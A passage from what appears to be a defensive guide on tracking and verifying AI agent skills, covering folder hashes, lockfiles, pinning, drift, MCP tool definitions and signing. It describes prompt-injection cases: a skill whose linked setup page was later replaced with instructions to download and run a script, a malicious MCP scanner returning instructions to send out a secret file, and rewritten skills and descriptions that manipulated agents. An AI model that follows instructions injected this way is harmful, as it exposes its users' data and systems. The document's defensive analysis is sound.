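Suppose the invented firm's deployment skill has three files: `SKILL.md`, a list of servers called `hosts.txt`, and `scripts/deploy.sh`. The script contains `chmod 600 .env`, which lets only the owner of `.env` read the passwords in it. If someone changes 600 to 604, the script will let other users of the server read the passwords too.

Let H stand for SHA-256, and let a, b and c be the hashes of the three files as the reviewer read them. Leaving out the executable settings, which stay the same, the folder hash F is

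F = H( `SKILL.md`, a; `hosts.txt`, b; `scripts/deploy.sh`, c )

The edit changes c to c′, which changes the list and therefore the folder hash:

F′ = H( `SKILL.md`, a; `hosts.txt`, b; `scripts/deploy.sh`, c′ )

| Hash of | Reviewed copy | Copy on the laptop | Result |
| - | - | - | - |
| `SKILL.md` | a | a | Match |
| `hosts.txt` | b | b | Match |
| `scripts/deploy.sh` | c | c′ | Mismatch |
| Whole folder | F | F′ | Mismatch |

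A tool that hashes only `SKILL.md` reports no change, because that file's hash is still a. A tool that hashes the whole folder detects a change, because F′ differs from F, but it can't tell which file changed from those two hashes. The firm should therefore store the three file hashes along with F. Comparing them with the current hashes shows that `scripts/deploy.sh` changed.

Salát also suggests using file hashes to save money by repeating a security analysis only on the files that changed. This works for checks on a single file, such as whether it contains a known malicious address. It works less well for the skill as a whole. If someone edits `deploy.sh`, a file containing the instruction "run `deploy.sh`" keeps the same hash, but the instruction now has a different effect.

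### What existing lockfiles cover

Skills CLI writes two lockfiles, and their hashes mean different things. The project lockfile, `skills-lock.json`, belongs in the project's repository, where the whole team can see changes to it. Each entry has the fields `source`, `sourceType` and `computedHash`. The installer computes `computedHash`, a SHA-256 hash, from the files on disk, including scripts, with the exceptions described above.

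The documented entry does not include a commit or release. If the files later stop matching the hash, a user can tell that they have changed but not which version to download to restore them. *Lock files*, the documentation for the compatible installer AgentSkills CLI, describes an additional field for the branch or tag if the user specified one. It also notes that the lockfile format is not part of the published standard for skills, so other tools do not have to follow it.

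The global lockfile, `~/.agents/.skill-lock.json`, covers skills that a developer has installed for all projects. Its `skillFolderHash` field contains a Git tree identifier, which is Git's hash of a folder. The hash covers the scripts as well as `SKILL.md`, but the installer gets it from GitHub instead of computing it from the installed files, so it describes the folder on GitHub. According to AgentSkills CLI, the hash exists only for skills from GitHub.

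The `skills check` command sends a skill's recorded identifier to a server, which compares it with the current one on GitHub, according to the Skills CLI documentation on updates. The command tells the developer if the author has published a new version, but it can still report that everything is up to date after someone has altered `deploy.sh` on the laptop, because it never reads the altered file.

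A firm could recompute the Git identifier from the files on disk, but Git normally uses the older SHA-1 hash for this. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 is the better choice for a new inventory.

GitHub's command-line program added commands for skills in April 2026, as a public preview that may still change. The installer writes the source repository, the tag or commit, and the Git tree identifier into the header of `SKILL.md` (GitHub, 2026). This information stays with the skill when someone copies the folder, so an inventory can still record where the copy came from.

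The added lines also make the installed `SKILL.md` different from the published one. A folder hash that a reviewer computes from the repository will therefore not match the hash on any laptop, so the firm has to compute the reference hash from a test installation. Even then, two laptops with the same skill content may have different hashes if one installed it by tag and the other by commit, because the header records which one the user asked for.

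According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, the installer takes the latest tagged release by default, or the newest content of the main branch if there is no release. With `--pin`, the user can choose a particular tag or commit. A commit identifier always refers to the same content, but the owner of a repository can usually move a tag to a different commit. Publishers can prevent this with an immutable release, which even the repository's administrators cannot alter. However, GitHub does not verify the skills, so pinning can also keep a malicious version in place.

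Like Vercel's, GitHub's update command doesn't detect edits to the installed files. According to GitHub's *gh-skill-update* (2026), it compares the identifier in the header of `SKILL.md` with the one on GitHub. A user who suspects an edit can download the original files again with `--force`, but this leaves any extra files in place, including any script an attacker has added. Deleting the folder before reinstalling removes those files too.

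Other lockfiles contain no folder hash. Astro's *lockfile* documents rosie, an installer that records a commit identifier for each skill from GitHub but no identifier for a skill from a local folder. Pinning is also weaker in rosie. GitHub's update command skips a pinned skill, while rosie keeps the tag or branch name and can still update the skill to a newer commit under that name.

Some tools hash only `SKILL.md`, and their field names can be misleading. *agent-skills-rs 0.3.1* stores this hash in a field called `skill_folder_hash`. If `SKILL.md` is missing, the tool's hashing function returns the hash of empty input instead of an error, so all folders without the file get the same valid-looking value. auto-skill and StepSecurity's scanner also record a hash for `SKILL.md` alone. A `SKILL.md` hash shows whether the main instructions changed, and *integrity* keeps one in addition to the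 folder hash. It cannot replace the folder hash, as the `chmod` example shows.

### Recording a hash and enforcing it

A stored hash protects a skill only if a program recomputes the hash, compares the two values and refuses to continue if they differ. Many skill tools only record the hash. The command list in Vercel Labs' *skills* has commands to add, list, update and remove skills, but none to check installed files against `skills-lock.json`. AgentSkills CLI suggests using `computedHash` for such a check in a team's automated builds. If the team's installer has no such check, the team would have to write one that follows the installer's sorting rule exactly.

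gskill has more of the missing functions. Its command `check --fail-on-drift` can stop an automated build, and `install --frozen-lockfile` reproduces the skills that the lockfile lists. skiletto, another installer, can import `skills-lock.json` and lists altered skills as well as those it does not manage. Its `sync` command makes the installed set match the lockfile, but it restores altered skills only if the user adds `--force`.

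Tank checks the hash earlier, before it unpacks a downloaded archive. It computes the archive's SHA-512 hash and aborts if this differs from the one in its lockfile. skm similarly lets a user give the expected SHA-256 hash of an archive.

NVIDIA's installer for the skills that come with NVFLARE, its software for training models across several organisations, checks installed folders for a narrower purpose, to keep an update from overwriting a developer's edits. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.tool.agent.skill_manager* (2026) shows that the installer hashes an installed skill before replacing it and stops if the files have changed. The check does not prevent an agent from using the altered skill in the meantime.

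| Tool | Recorded value | What it compares |
| - | - | - |
| Skills CLI, project | SHA-256 of the folder | Nothing, going by its list of commands |
| Skills CLI, global | Git tree identifier | The record with GitHub |
| GitHub | Git tree identifier | The record with GitHub |
| NVIDIA | SHA-256 of the folder | Installed files with the record, before an update |
| Tank | SHA-512 of the archive | The download with the record, before unpacking |
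| *integrity* | SHA-256 of the folder and of `SKILL.md` | Installed files with the record |

### Checks at installation, deployment and loading

A check at installation compares a download with an expected value before the files reach the agent's folder. It can stop a damaged or substituted download, but it can't detect later edits to the installed files. It also doesn't cover skills that are used without being installed. For example, the `skills use` command in Vercel Labs' program puts a skill in a temporary folder and passes its instructions to an agent.

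In a deployment check, the firm hashes the files of an approved skill when distributing it to laptops or servers and compares the result with the hash of the version the reviewer read, as Anthropic advises. This detects a new version published between review and distribution, provided that the stored hash was computed from the reviewed files and not from the files being distributed.

A check at loading runs just before the agent reads the skill, so it can catch edits made on the laptop. Salát recommends that agents do this. An installer cannot do it alone, because it is usually not running when an agent opens a skill. Either the agent has to support the check, or the firm has to start the agent through a program that checks the folders first. Such a program misses skills that appear during the session, for example when a developer switches to another branch.

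Even a check at loading leaves some time between the check and the use of the files. Consider this invented sequence:

| Time | Event |
| - | - |
| 10:00:00 | The checking program hashes the folder and finds a match |
| 10:00:02 | Another program replaces `deploy.sh` |
| 10:00:05 | The agent runs the replaced script |
| 10:00:09 | The other program puts the original back |

The check at 10:00:00 correctly found a match, and a second check at 10:01 would too, but in between the agent ran a script that nobody had reviewed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It especially affects skills because an agent may read `SKILL.md` at the start of a session and run a script from the same folder an hour later. Checking more often shortens the time between check and use but does not eliminate it.

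To close the gap, the program has to make sure that the agent uses the same bytes the program checked. It can copy the skill to a folder that other programs cannot change, hash the copy, and let the agent load only that copy. The program has to make the copy first, because if it hashes the original and then copies it, someone can change the original between the two steps.

NVIDIA's installer can record a hash that doesn't match the files it installed. It checks for symbolic links when it plans an installation and again just before copying, because, as a comment in the code explains, the source could change in between. But it doesn't hash the new copy. It stores the hash from the plan with the copied files, so if a script changed after the plan, the record is wrong from the start. The next update would report the mismatch as a local edit.

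gskill describes a safer sequence. It places the files in a staging area, verifies them there, and then moves them into place by renaming, while a lock keeps other installations out. Renaming a complete folder also prevents an agent from loading a half-copied skill. After that, the files are only as safe as the permissions on the folder. If the agent or another program running as the same user can write there, the gap opens again.

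### The first recorded hash

When an installer first records a skill's hash, it usually has nothing to compare the hash with, so it treats the files it received as the standard for later checks. If a skill from a public registry already steals passwords when a firm installs it, the recorded hash is that of the password-stealing version. If the author later removes the malicious code, the check will report the repaired skill as changed.

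The hash in the inventory should therefore come from the approval, not the installation. A reviewer can download the skill once, read that copy, hash it and store the value, and the copy on every laptop then has to match it. This check is only as good as the review, but it ties the hash to content that someone examined. Likewise, if a user downloads an archive, hashes it unread and enters the value in skm, that hash offers no more assurance than an automatic first record.

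Comparing hashes across machines gives some extra evidence. If 39 of the invented firm's laptops have the hash F for the deployment skill and one has F′, someone should inspect that laptop. Agreement among all 40 proves less, because they may all have downloaded the same bad version.

When a developer runs `skills update`, Skills CLI downloads the latest version of the skill, installs it and replaces the old hash in the lockfile with the new one. The user can skip the confirmation with `-y`. The new hash matches the installed skill, so the firm's automated check can pass while unreviewed code reaches every laptop. To prevent this, the firm has to compare the new lockfile with its approvals before it accepts the change. Keeping an attacker from rewriting the stored values is a separate problem.

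### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show that a skill is safe, so some lockfiles also record a safety judgement. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, for example, includes the result of a security analysis, but the reader then depends on the quality of that analysis.

The hash also doesn't cover packages that a script fetches when it runs. Suppose `deploy.sh` uses npm, the usual package installer for JavaScript, to fetch `rimraf` without naming a version. A new release of `rimraf` can change what the skill does while its folder hash remains F.

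Changes of this kind are common in ordinary software. Lindquist's *ReSolVer* reports preliminary results for 100 JavaScript projects that had published both a list of the packages they needed and a lockfile with exact versions. Running `npm install` from the list alone produced a different lockfile for 97 of them. The same request no longer led to the same recorded set of packages, though this does not mean that any package was harmful.

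The skill's author can reduce this risk by putting npm's own lockfile in the skill folder and having the script install packages with `npm ci`, which follows that lockfile and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the package list. The folder hash then covers the exact versions and npm's hashes of the packages. But `computedHash` leaves out `node_modules`, where npm puts the packages, so someone could still edit them there without causing a mismatch.

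## Keeping the inventory true as skills change

An inventory that was correct when a firm compiled it can be wrong a day later, even if nobody at the firm has edited a skill. Engineers call this difference between the record and what is installed or running "drift". Drift in skills has four main causes, and checking the folder hashes can reveal only those that change files.

| Cause | Do the skill's files change? | What to compare |
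| - | - | - |
| An automatic update | Yes | The folder hash |
| A new version of a web page that the skill tells the agent to read | No | The page |
| A change to a tool on a remote MCP server | No | The tool's definition and results |
| An agent that installs, writes or edits skills | Yes | The list of skill folders and their hashes |

### Automatic updates and pinning

Claude Code gets plugins, which can contain skills, from marketplaces, catalogues that anyone can host in a Git repository. According to Anthropic, a marketplace's owner updates it by pushing changes to the repository, and users can then refresh their copy with a command. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that background updates are the default in Claude Code and Codex, so users often don't need to run the command.

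Cursor can also pick up new plugin versions automatically. According to *Plugin Update & Version Management*, a thread on Cursor's forum, this refresh runs at most once every 10 minutes, so a plugin could in principle change up to 144 times between daily scans. Cursor doesn't display which version a user has, but the plugin's folder on disk is named after the commit identifier, so a scanner can read it there.

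The usual defence is pinning, which means keeping one version until someone decides to change it. Because an API request without a version number runs the latest upload, Anthropic advises firms to pin versions in production and to use the latest version only for development and testing. Firms should also keep the previous version in case they need to go back to it, and give every update a full security review.

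Pinning delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose the author of a skill fixes a serious flaw on Monday. A laptop that follows the latest version may have the fix that day, while a pinned laptop keeps the flaw until someone reviews the update, perhaps nine days later. But if Monday's update is malicious and the registry removes it on Wednesday, the pinned laptop never gets it.

A firm can combine the two approaches by pinning every skill and having a program propose updates once they are a few days old. *SHA pin first-party GitHub Actions*, a proposed change to a software project on GitHub, does this for the project's automated build steps. It pins each step to a commit, and a bot proposes newer versions after a three-day wait. The wait helps only if someone discovers a bad release within those three days. Attackers can also wait before acting. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI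 skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes copies of popular skills on skills.sh that turned malicious only after many people had installed them.

Pinning seems the better default for skills that run scripts with a user's full rights, as long as the firm sets a deadline for reviewing updates and a shorter one for security fixes. Without a deadline, pinned skills are easy to forget. GitHub's update command, for example, skips them with only a notice, which a busy developer can ignore. The inventory should therefore record the newest available version and its release date next to the pinned version, so that a skill 40 days behind stands out.

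Who controls the pin also matters. Anthropic lets the owner of a Claude Code marketplace pin each plugin to a commit. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins have no version pinning and no content hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. This is a fair description of a plugin whose marketplace entry names no commit. Users can pin the marketplace itself only to a branch or tag, so its owner can still change which commit they get. A firm that wants to choose the commit itself has to host its own marketplace.

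Even a correct pin can fail if the software doesn't enforce it. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that the commit they received was the pinned one. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. A firm can protect itself against such failures by hashing the files after every download and comparing the result with the approved hash.

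Some products tie approval to a hash of the skill's content. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* describes how an administrator can mark a skill as trusted in the company's scanner. Any change to the skill requires a new approval. However, a trusted skill passes all later scans even if they find serious problems, so approvals also need an expiry date.

### A linked page that changed after the scan

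In June 2026, AIR showed how a skill can become harmful without any change to its files (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR made a skill for building brand landing pages and got it accepted into a public collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill contained an instruction to follow setup documentation on a website AIR controlled. While the scanners were checking the skill, that page contained ordinary documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses, marked the skill as safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

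AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It based this number on the email addresses it received, and nobody has confirmed it independently. AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR. Later, in September, AIR wrote that it had "seized control" of over 26,000 agents, although by its earlier account it had only collected email addresses from them.

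Other parts of the story are easier to check. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the GitHub traces, including the request to add the skill to the collection, the review and the file itself. The file was still public on 23 September, and Hoppe found no malicious code in it. The Hacker News also considers the method sound, because the scanners check only the files they receive and other researchers have independently shown that they miss content behind links.

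The skill's files would still have matched their hash after the attack, because AIR changed only the page on its server, not the link in `SKILL.md`. Pinning the skill would not have helped either, since there was no new version. A reviewer who opened the link before approving the skill would have found only harmless documentation.

Many skills rely on outside pages in this way. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified sources. This is again the company's own count, and it doesn't measure how many of those sources are harmful. It is often sensible for an agent to read current documentation.

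A scanner can at least report that a skill depends on such a page. Snyk's *duende-docs* (2026), a security audit displayed on skills.sh, rates as medium risk a skill that fetches a software maker's documentation while it runs. The audit reports that whoever controls the page can influence the agent, though not that the skill does harm. An inventory needs to record this potential for outside influence.

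### Tools that change on a remote server

An MCP server sends the agent a definition of each tool it offers, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of accepted inputs. The model uses this definition to decide when to call the tool and what to send. If the server belongs to another company, that company can change a definition at any time, and the agent will get the new one the next time it fetches the tool list.

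For example, the invented firm's deployment skill has the agent call a tool named `publish` on the hosting company's server. The tool has an optional input, `target`, which defaults to `staging`, a private test site. The hosting company then changes the default to `production`. The next time a developer asks for a test deployment, the agent leaves out `target` as usual, and the unfinished website goes live. Nobody attacked the firm, and the skill's folder still has the hash F.

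A hash of the definition would have shown this change. A tool's results are harder to check. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who connects Gemini CLI to a remote security scanner without knowing that an attacker runs it. The scanner first returns ordinary warnings to gain the developer's trust, and later returns an instruction to send a secret file to the attacker. The tool's definition could stay the same throughout.

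Gemini CLI ignored this instruction in its plain form. Zhang and colleagues then used a program to generate less obvious versions for ten harmful tasks, and the agent carried out nine of them. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 models with permission for every action, so this finding may not hold for newer models or stricter settings. Still, a firm can't rely on the model to reject a bad result. Limiting which files and websites the agent can reach would help even when the model is fooled.

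### Recording links and tool definitions

A skill's record should list everything outside its folder that can change what the agent does. Red Hat points out that a skill may run a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the skill. Someone therefore has to search the scripts as well as `SKILL.md`. Anthropic's review checklist includes looking for web addresses and network calls, listing the tools a skill uses, and checking that links lead to the expected domains.

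The deployment skill's record could gain a part like this one, again with invented values:

```yaml
external references:
  - type: web page
    content: setup guide of the hosting company
    mentioned in: SKILL.md, line 31
    host after redirects: the hosting company's own site
    page hash: SHA-256, begins 5be07c44
    stored copy: reviews/2026-09-14/setup-guide
    last compared: 5 October 2026, 09:04 UTC

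  - type: MCP tool
    server: hosting
    tool: publish
    definition hash: SHA-256, begins e6201b9d
    stored copy: reviews/2026-09-14/publish-definition
    last compared: 5 October 2026, 09:04 UTC
```

To hash a tool definition, a program requests the server's list of tools and takes the name, description and inputs of each one. It writes these fields in a fixed order with fixed spacing, because a server may arrange them differently each time without changing their meaning, and then hashes each tool separately. The firm should keep the text as well as the hash, since the text is needed to see what changed, such as `staging` becoming `production`. The program should also report added or removed tools, and any change to the general instructions that some servers send when an agent connects.

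Each of the available methods has a cost and a weakness.

| Method | What it does | Cost | What it misses |
| - | - | - | - |
| Putting a copy of the page in the skill folder | The agent reads the reviewed text, and the folder hash covers it | Someone has to update the copy when the product changes | Further links inside the copy |
| Hashing the linked page | Reports any change since the review | False alarms from dates, adverts and small corrections | A site that shows the checking program and the agent different pages |
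| Hashing tool definitions | Reports new descriptions, inputs and defaults | A review each time the server's owner rewrites a description | A tool that behaves differently under the same definition |
| Allowing only listed hosts | Blocks or reports requests to any other site | Tasks that fail until someone adds a host | Changes to pages on a listed host |

Copying the page gives the strongest protection because the agent no longer needs the outside page. This works well for a setup guide that changes twice a year, but not for a price list that changes every hour. The developer also has to replace the link in `SKILL.md` with the path of the copy, or the agent may still open the original.

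A list of allowed hosts works only if something other than the model enforces it, such as a firewall or the agent's sandbox. An enforced list would have stopped AIR's skill at any firm that had not listed AIR's site. But an employee who wanted the skill might have found ordinary documentation on the site and had it added to the list. Large shared hosts are another weakness, because a firm that allows all of GitHub lets its agents read any page that anyone publishes there.

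The program that connects the agent to the server should check tool definitions against the reference hash, using the same response that the model is about to receive. If a separate scanner fetches the definitions, the agent may get different ones later. Some servers also offer different tools to different users, so the firm may need a reference hash for each kind of account. If the server's owner publishes its software, the firm can avoid much of this by running a fixed version itself, but it then has to install security fixes too.

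### Skills that agents install or write themselves

Agents can already find and install skills without a person choosing each one. Zhang and colleagues report that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an OpenClaw agent browse the registry and add skills as it needs them. A published skill can also install other skills as part of its normal work. Snyk's *aif* (2026) describes one that installs other people's skills from skills.sh and then runs a security scan on each.

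These examples show that agents can install skills by themselves, but not how often they do. A user has to install "Find Skills" first, and the number of downloads doesn't show how many more skills the agents added. An inventory could help determine this by recording whether a person or an agent installed each skill.

When researchers at the security company Island asked several agents to find skills and MCP servers, some recommended malicious ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). Asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. Asked for a skill for writing film-like prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also gave the installation steps for a malicious one in the same run. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository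 more closely and refused to recommend it. A user had asked for the software in every case, so the tests cover poor choices, not unprompted installation.

Agents may also fail to notice that an installed skill is harmful. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenClaw ten skills that scanners had flagged as malicious. Only one led it to do harm in its original form. After the researchers' program rewrote the skills, eight to ten did, depending on the model. The models (Kimi-K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) all have successors now, but in this test the agent's own judgement gave little protection against anyone who kept revising a skill until it worked.

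Other agents, such as Hermes, write skills from their own experience. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to systems such as Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft and could save a successful solution to a new task as a skill for later. Self-written skills slightly lowered agents' pass rates in SkillsBench, and Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason is that such skills can contain wrong or overly specific rules. An agent that saves a bad rule will repeat the mistake in later sessions, so a self-written skill can do damage even if nobody intends it.

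A firm can respond by forbidding such skills, by requiring approval, or by allowing and logging them.

Forbidding agents to write their own skills keeps the inventory simplest. An administrator makes the skill folders read-only, so the agent can load skills but not add or change them. The administrator's account has to own the folders, because an agent running under the developer's account can usually undo any setting the developer can. The firm loses any useful procedures its agents would have saved. The ban is also incomplete, since an agent may still write the same procedure into a project's notes and read it there the next day.

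If new skills need approval, the agent saves them in a separate folder that no agent loads from. A reviewer reads each one, records its hash and moves it to the real skill folder. Anthropic advises that skill authors should not review their own work, and the same should apply to an agent that writes a skill. The main drawback is the time reviewers need. If each of the firm's 200 developers had an agent that proposed one skill a week, and each review took 15 minutes, reviewing would take 50 hours a week. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving skills without reading them.

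Logging takes the least work and lets agents use their skills immediately. Each entry should give the time, the agent, the model, the session and the folder's hash before and after the change. If a skill turns out to be bad, the firm can trace it to the session that produced it and find any later versions. But by then the agent may have used the skill many times, so logging alone is suitable only where a bad skill could do little harm.

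A team can reasonably log the skills an agent adds to itself when it runs in a temporary sandbox with no passwords or customer data, require approval before a skill goes to a second machine, and forbid self-added skills on systems that can change the live website. The inventory should list agent-written skills in all three settings, with the agent as author and a person as owner.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

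The longer the time between checks, the more often agents can use a changed skill before anyone notices. Suppose the invented firm checks the folder hashes once a day, and its agents use the deployment skill 10 times an hour, day and night. A bad update then reaches all 200 machines at once.

If the update is equally likely to arrive at any time, it arrives on average halfway between two checks. The average delay is therefore 12 hours, and agents use the bad version about 12 × 10 = 120 times before the firm detects it. In general, with T hours between checks and r uses an hour, agents use the bad version r × T ÷ 2 times on average.

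| Check | Average delay | Average uses before detection | Most uses before detection | Checks of this skill per day |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Daily | 12 hours | 120 | 240 | 200 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 5 | 10 | 4,800 |
| At every load | Until the next use | 0 | 0 | 240 |

Checking at every load gives the best result in this example and needs far fewer checks than an hourly scan, because it skips the machines where nobody is using the skill. But the agent, or a program that starts it, has to support this check. The result of zero also holds only if nothing alters a file between the check and the file's use.

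A firm that can check only once a day should choose the hour carefully. Suppose the same 240 daily uses all fall between 09:00 and 17:00, at 30 an hour. A check just before 09:00 catches every overnight update before anyone uses it, and an average of 40 uses precede detection. With a check at 17:00, an overnight update stays in place for the whole next working day, and the average rises to 200. On either schedule, an attacker who knows the time of the check can get 240 uses by making the change just after it. Checking at unpredictable times makes this harder to plan.

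The numbers also depend on how far the change spreads. If someone alters the skill on one typical laptop, the altered version is used only 0.05 times an hour, or 0.6 times in 12 hours. Automatic updates are more dangerous because they can reach every machine within minutes.

Hashing the folder more often doesn't shorten the delay for linked pages and remote tools, because changes to them don't alter the folder hash. If the firm compares the setup guide with its stored copy once a day, it will discover a harmful change after 12 hours on average. To remove that delay, the firm would have to route the agent's web requests through a program that compares each page with the approved copy before the agent reads it. Even a spelling correction by the hosting company would then stop work, so this check makes sense mainly for pages that tell an agent what to install or run.

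## Checking who published a skill and protecting the record

All the checks so far compare a skill with a reference value, such as the folder hash F of the invented firm's deployment skill. The firm also needs to know who approved the files behind that value and whether anyone has since changed the value. Signatures help identify who approved the files. The stored value needs other protection, because an agent can often write to the file that holds it.

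### Signing a skill step by step

1. The publisher finishes the skill and hashes the whole folder.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key and distributes the signature with the skill.
3. The user's installer hashes the folder it received.
4. The installer uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature fits this hash.
5. A policy, which the user's organisation writes, decides whether that key may approve skills.

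The signature check gives the same result for everyone, but each organisation has to make its own list of acceptable keys. Without that list, a skill signed with an attacker's key also passes.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends that registries require signatures on all skills, but its sample code for checking them is not safe to copy unchanged. The code takes the public key as an input without specifying where the key comes from. If an installer reads the key from the same download as the skill, an attacker can supply a malicious skill, a new key and a matching signature. The sample also checks only one file, so an attacker could change a script next to it without the check detecting it.

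According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, each skill NVIDIA signs has a file named `skill.oms.sig` in its folder, and the signature covers everything else in the folder. The user downloads NVIDIA's certificate, which identifies the keys that may sign for NVIDIA, and runs a verification program. The check fails if anyone has changed or added a file. An option makes the program ignore added files, which is risky because an added file can be a script.

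Users following NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from NVIDIA's GitHub repository for skills. An attacker who took over that repository might replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together. A firm should therefore confirm the certificate once through another channel and then keep its own copy.

Some installers also alter signed skills. GitHub's installer adds lines to `SKILL.md`, and ClawHub can generate a `skill-card.md` file. Either change should make NVIDIA's strict check fail on the installed folder, even if nobody has attacked it. The firm should therefore check the signature on the original download.

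### Why an author's name proves nothing

The author label is free text, so a skill can contain the line `author: anthropic` even if Anthropic has never seen the skill. OWASP lists malicious skills that used the names of Google and other well-known services. An attacker can also copy NVIDIA's name, but cannot produce a signature that verifies against NVIDIA's certificate without one of NVIDIA's private keys.

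Words such as "verified" in a skill's description don't prove who published it, but they can influence which skill an agent chooses. *skills registry threat models* (2026) cites a study in which four models had to choose between two equivalent skills, one of which had a manipulated description. The models chose the manipulated version 77.6% of the time on average. The manipulations included claims of official approval, exaggerated abilities, and commands to use the skill.

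The source information that GitHub writes into `SKILL.md` is also plain text, so someone could copy it from a genuine skill into a malicious one. Because the update command checks only the copied identifier, it would report the malicious skill as up to date.

An inventory should therefore record whether someone checked each name and source or merely copied them. According to *Skills CLI*, the documentation for the OpenClaw agent's skill commands, the `verify` command adds a link to a skill's commit as a verified source if ClawHub itself has traced the skill to that commit. An address that only the publisher has declared stays in the raw data.

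Even a genuine publisher name can later refer to someone else. Some registries let owners transfer a skill, and its next update comes from the new owner. If both owners sign their releases, comparing the new key with the old one reveals the transfer.

Some tools use "signing" for a weaker check. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Signet* describes a tool that "signs" installed skills by storing their SHA-256 hashes. These hashes can reveal later changes but not who published the skills.

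### Signing with a login

Ordinary signing requires publishers to protect a private key for years and users to find the right public key. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids much of this by using accounts that people already have. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes its main parts, which would work for a skill as follows:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account.
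2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account for a few minutes.
3. The program signs the skill's hash, and a public log called Rekor records the signature and the time.
4. The program discards the private key.

The user's installer checks the signature, the certificate and the time in the log. The firm's policy can then name an account instead of a key, for example the automated release process of `example-firm/agent-skills`. The publisher has no long-lived key to lose, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as the publisher. The real owner can check the public log for signatures they did not make.

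### Recording where a release came from

Provenance adds the source and the process to the publisher's identity. SLSA, a widely used framework for this, has the system that builds a release write a signed statement about it. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), SLSA takes the form of the statement from an older framework called in-toto. It names the product by its hash, gives the type of claim and then makes the claim. For the firm's deployment skill, a simplified statement could look like this, with invented values:

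```yaml
subject: deploy-site, SHA-256 begins a41f09d2
type of claim: build provenance
claim:
  builder: the firm's release service
  source: example-firm/agent-skills, commit 7c1e90b
  instructions: release.yml
  parameters: none
  tools used: packaging program, with its hash
```

If an attacker builds a changed copy on their own laptop, that copy will not have a valid statement from the release service. The firm has to trust the service to report its work accurately, and the scripts that run during a build must not have access to the signing key.

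Provenance is less useful for many skills than for compiled software. As *skills registry threat models* points out, the published skill is often the repository folder itself, with no build step. In that case, the provenance statement mainly links a hash to a commit. Provenance is more useful for a skill that contains a compiled program, since a reviewer cannot easily tell which source code produced the program.

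### Which registries and tools support this

In late 2026, many registries could identify who uploaded a skill, but few let users check the downloaded files cryptographically. In June of that year, *skills registry threat models* described provenance for skills as mostly absent, with some registries offering it only for plugins. NVIDIA made a similar point when it announced its own signed skills.

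ClawHub checks more than it did in February, when publishing there required no signature or formal review. OpenClaw says every skill now has a Skill Card, and that ClawHub itself has checked the publisher and origin listed on it. But the `verify` command reports a decision from ClawHub's server, and its documentation describes no publisher signature that users can check for themselves, so users who rely on the command have to trust the registry. Official publishers also bypass the trust check applied to community skills, so an attacker with an official account would face fewer obstacles.

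Chainguard, a software-security company, has a skills registry in beta that gives each skill a SHA-256 hash and assigns it to one organisation. Its introductory guide, from June, has no step for checking a signature. On skills.sh, publishers can add their own protection. For example, Prompt Security's *Hermes Attestation Guardian* comes with a signed list of file hashes, which users check before they trust the files. The commands for this check are in the skill's instructions, so an altered copy of the skill could include altered commands.

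The open-source project *SkillLedger* claims to provide Sigstore signatures, SLSA provenance and a public log for skills, and to block any skill that fails its checks. ClawHub's *Skillsign* describes a smaller tool that signs skill folders and keeps a list of trusted authors. ClawHub's scan marks this tool as suspicious because of its sensitive capabilities. That does not show that the tool is malicious, but a firm should review it before giving it a signing key.

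| Source of the skill | Evidence of origin | Publisher signature that users can check |
| - | - | - |
| NVIDIA | Signature over the whole folder | Yes |
| ClawHub | Publisher and origin as checked by the registry | No documented check |
| GitHub's installer | Plain text in `SKILL.md` | No documented check |
| Chainguard | Organisation's account and a hash | No check in the guide |
| Prompt Security on skills.sh | Signed list of hashes | Yes, by hand |
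| *SkillLedger* | Sigstore and SLSA | Yes, by its own account |

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signing key can be stolen, but registry logins are often easier to steal because they commonly use a single access token that never expires and covers everything the owner publishes. According to *skills registry threat models*, the token often sits unencrypted in the user's home directory, where any program running as that user can read it. A malicious skill on a developer's laptop could therefore publish harmful updates to the developer's own skills. If the developer kept a separate signing key on another device, those updates would fail a signature check.

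After a signing key is stolen, the firm has to distinguish older, legitimate signatures from the thief's. A timestamp from an independent service shows that a signature already existed at a certain time, so the firm can keep accepting signatures timestamped before the theft. A date inside the skill doesn't show this, because the thief can enter any date.

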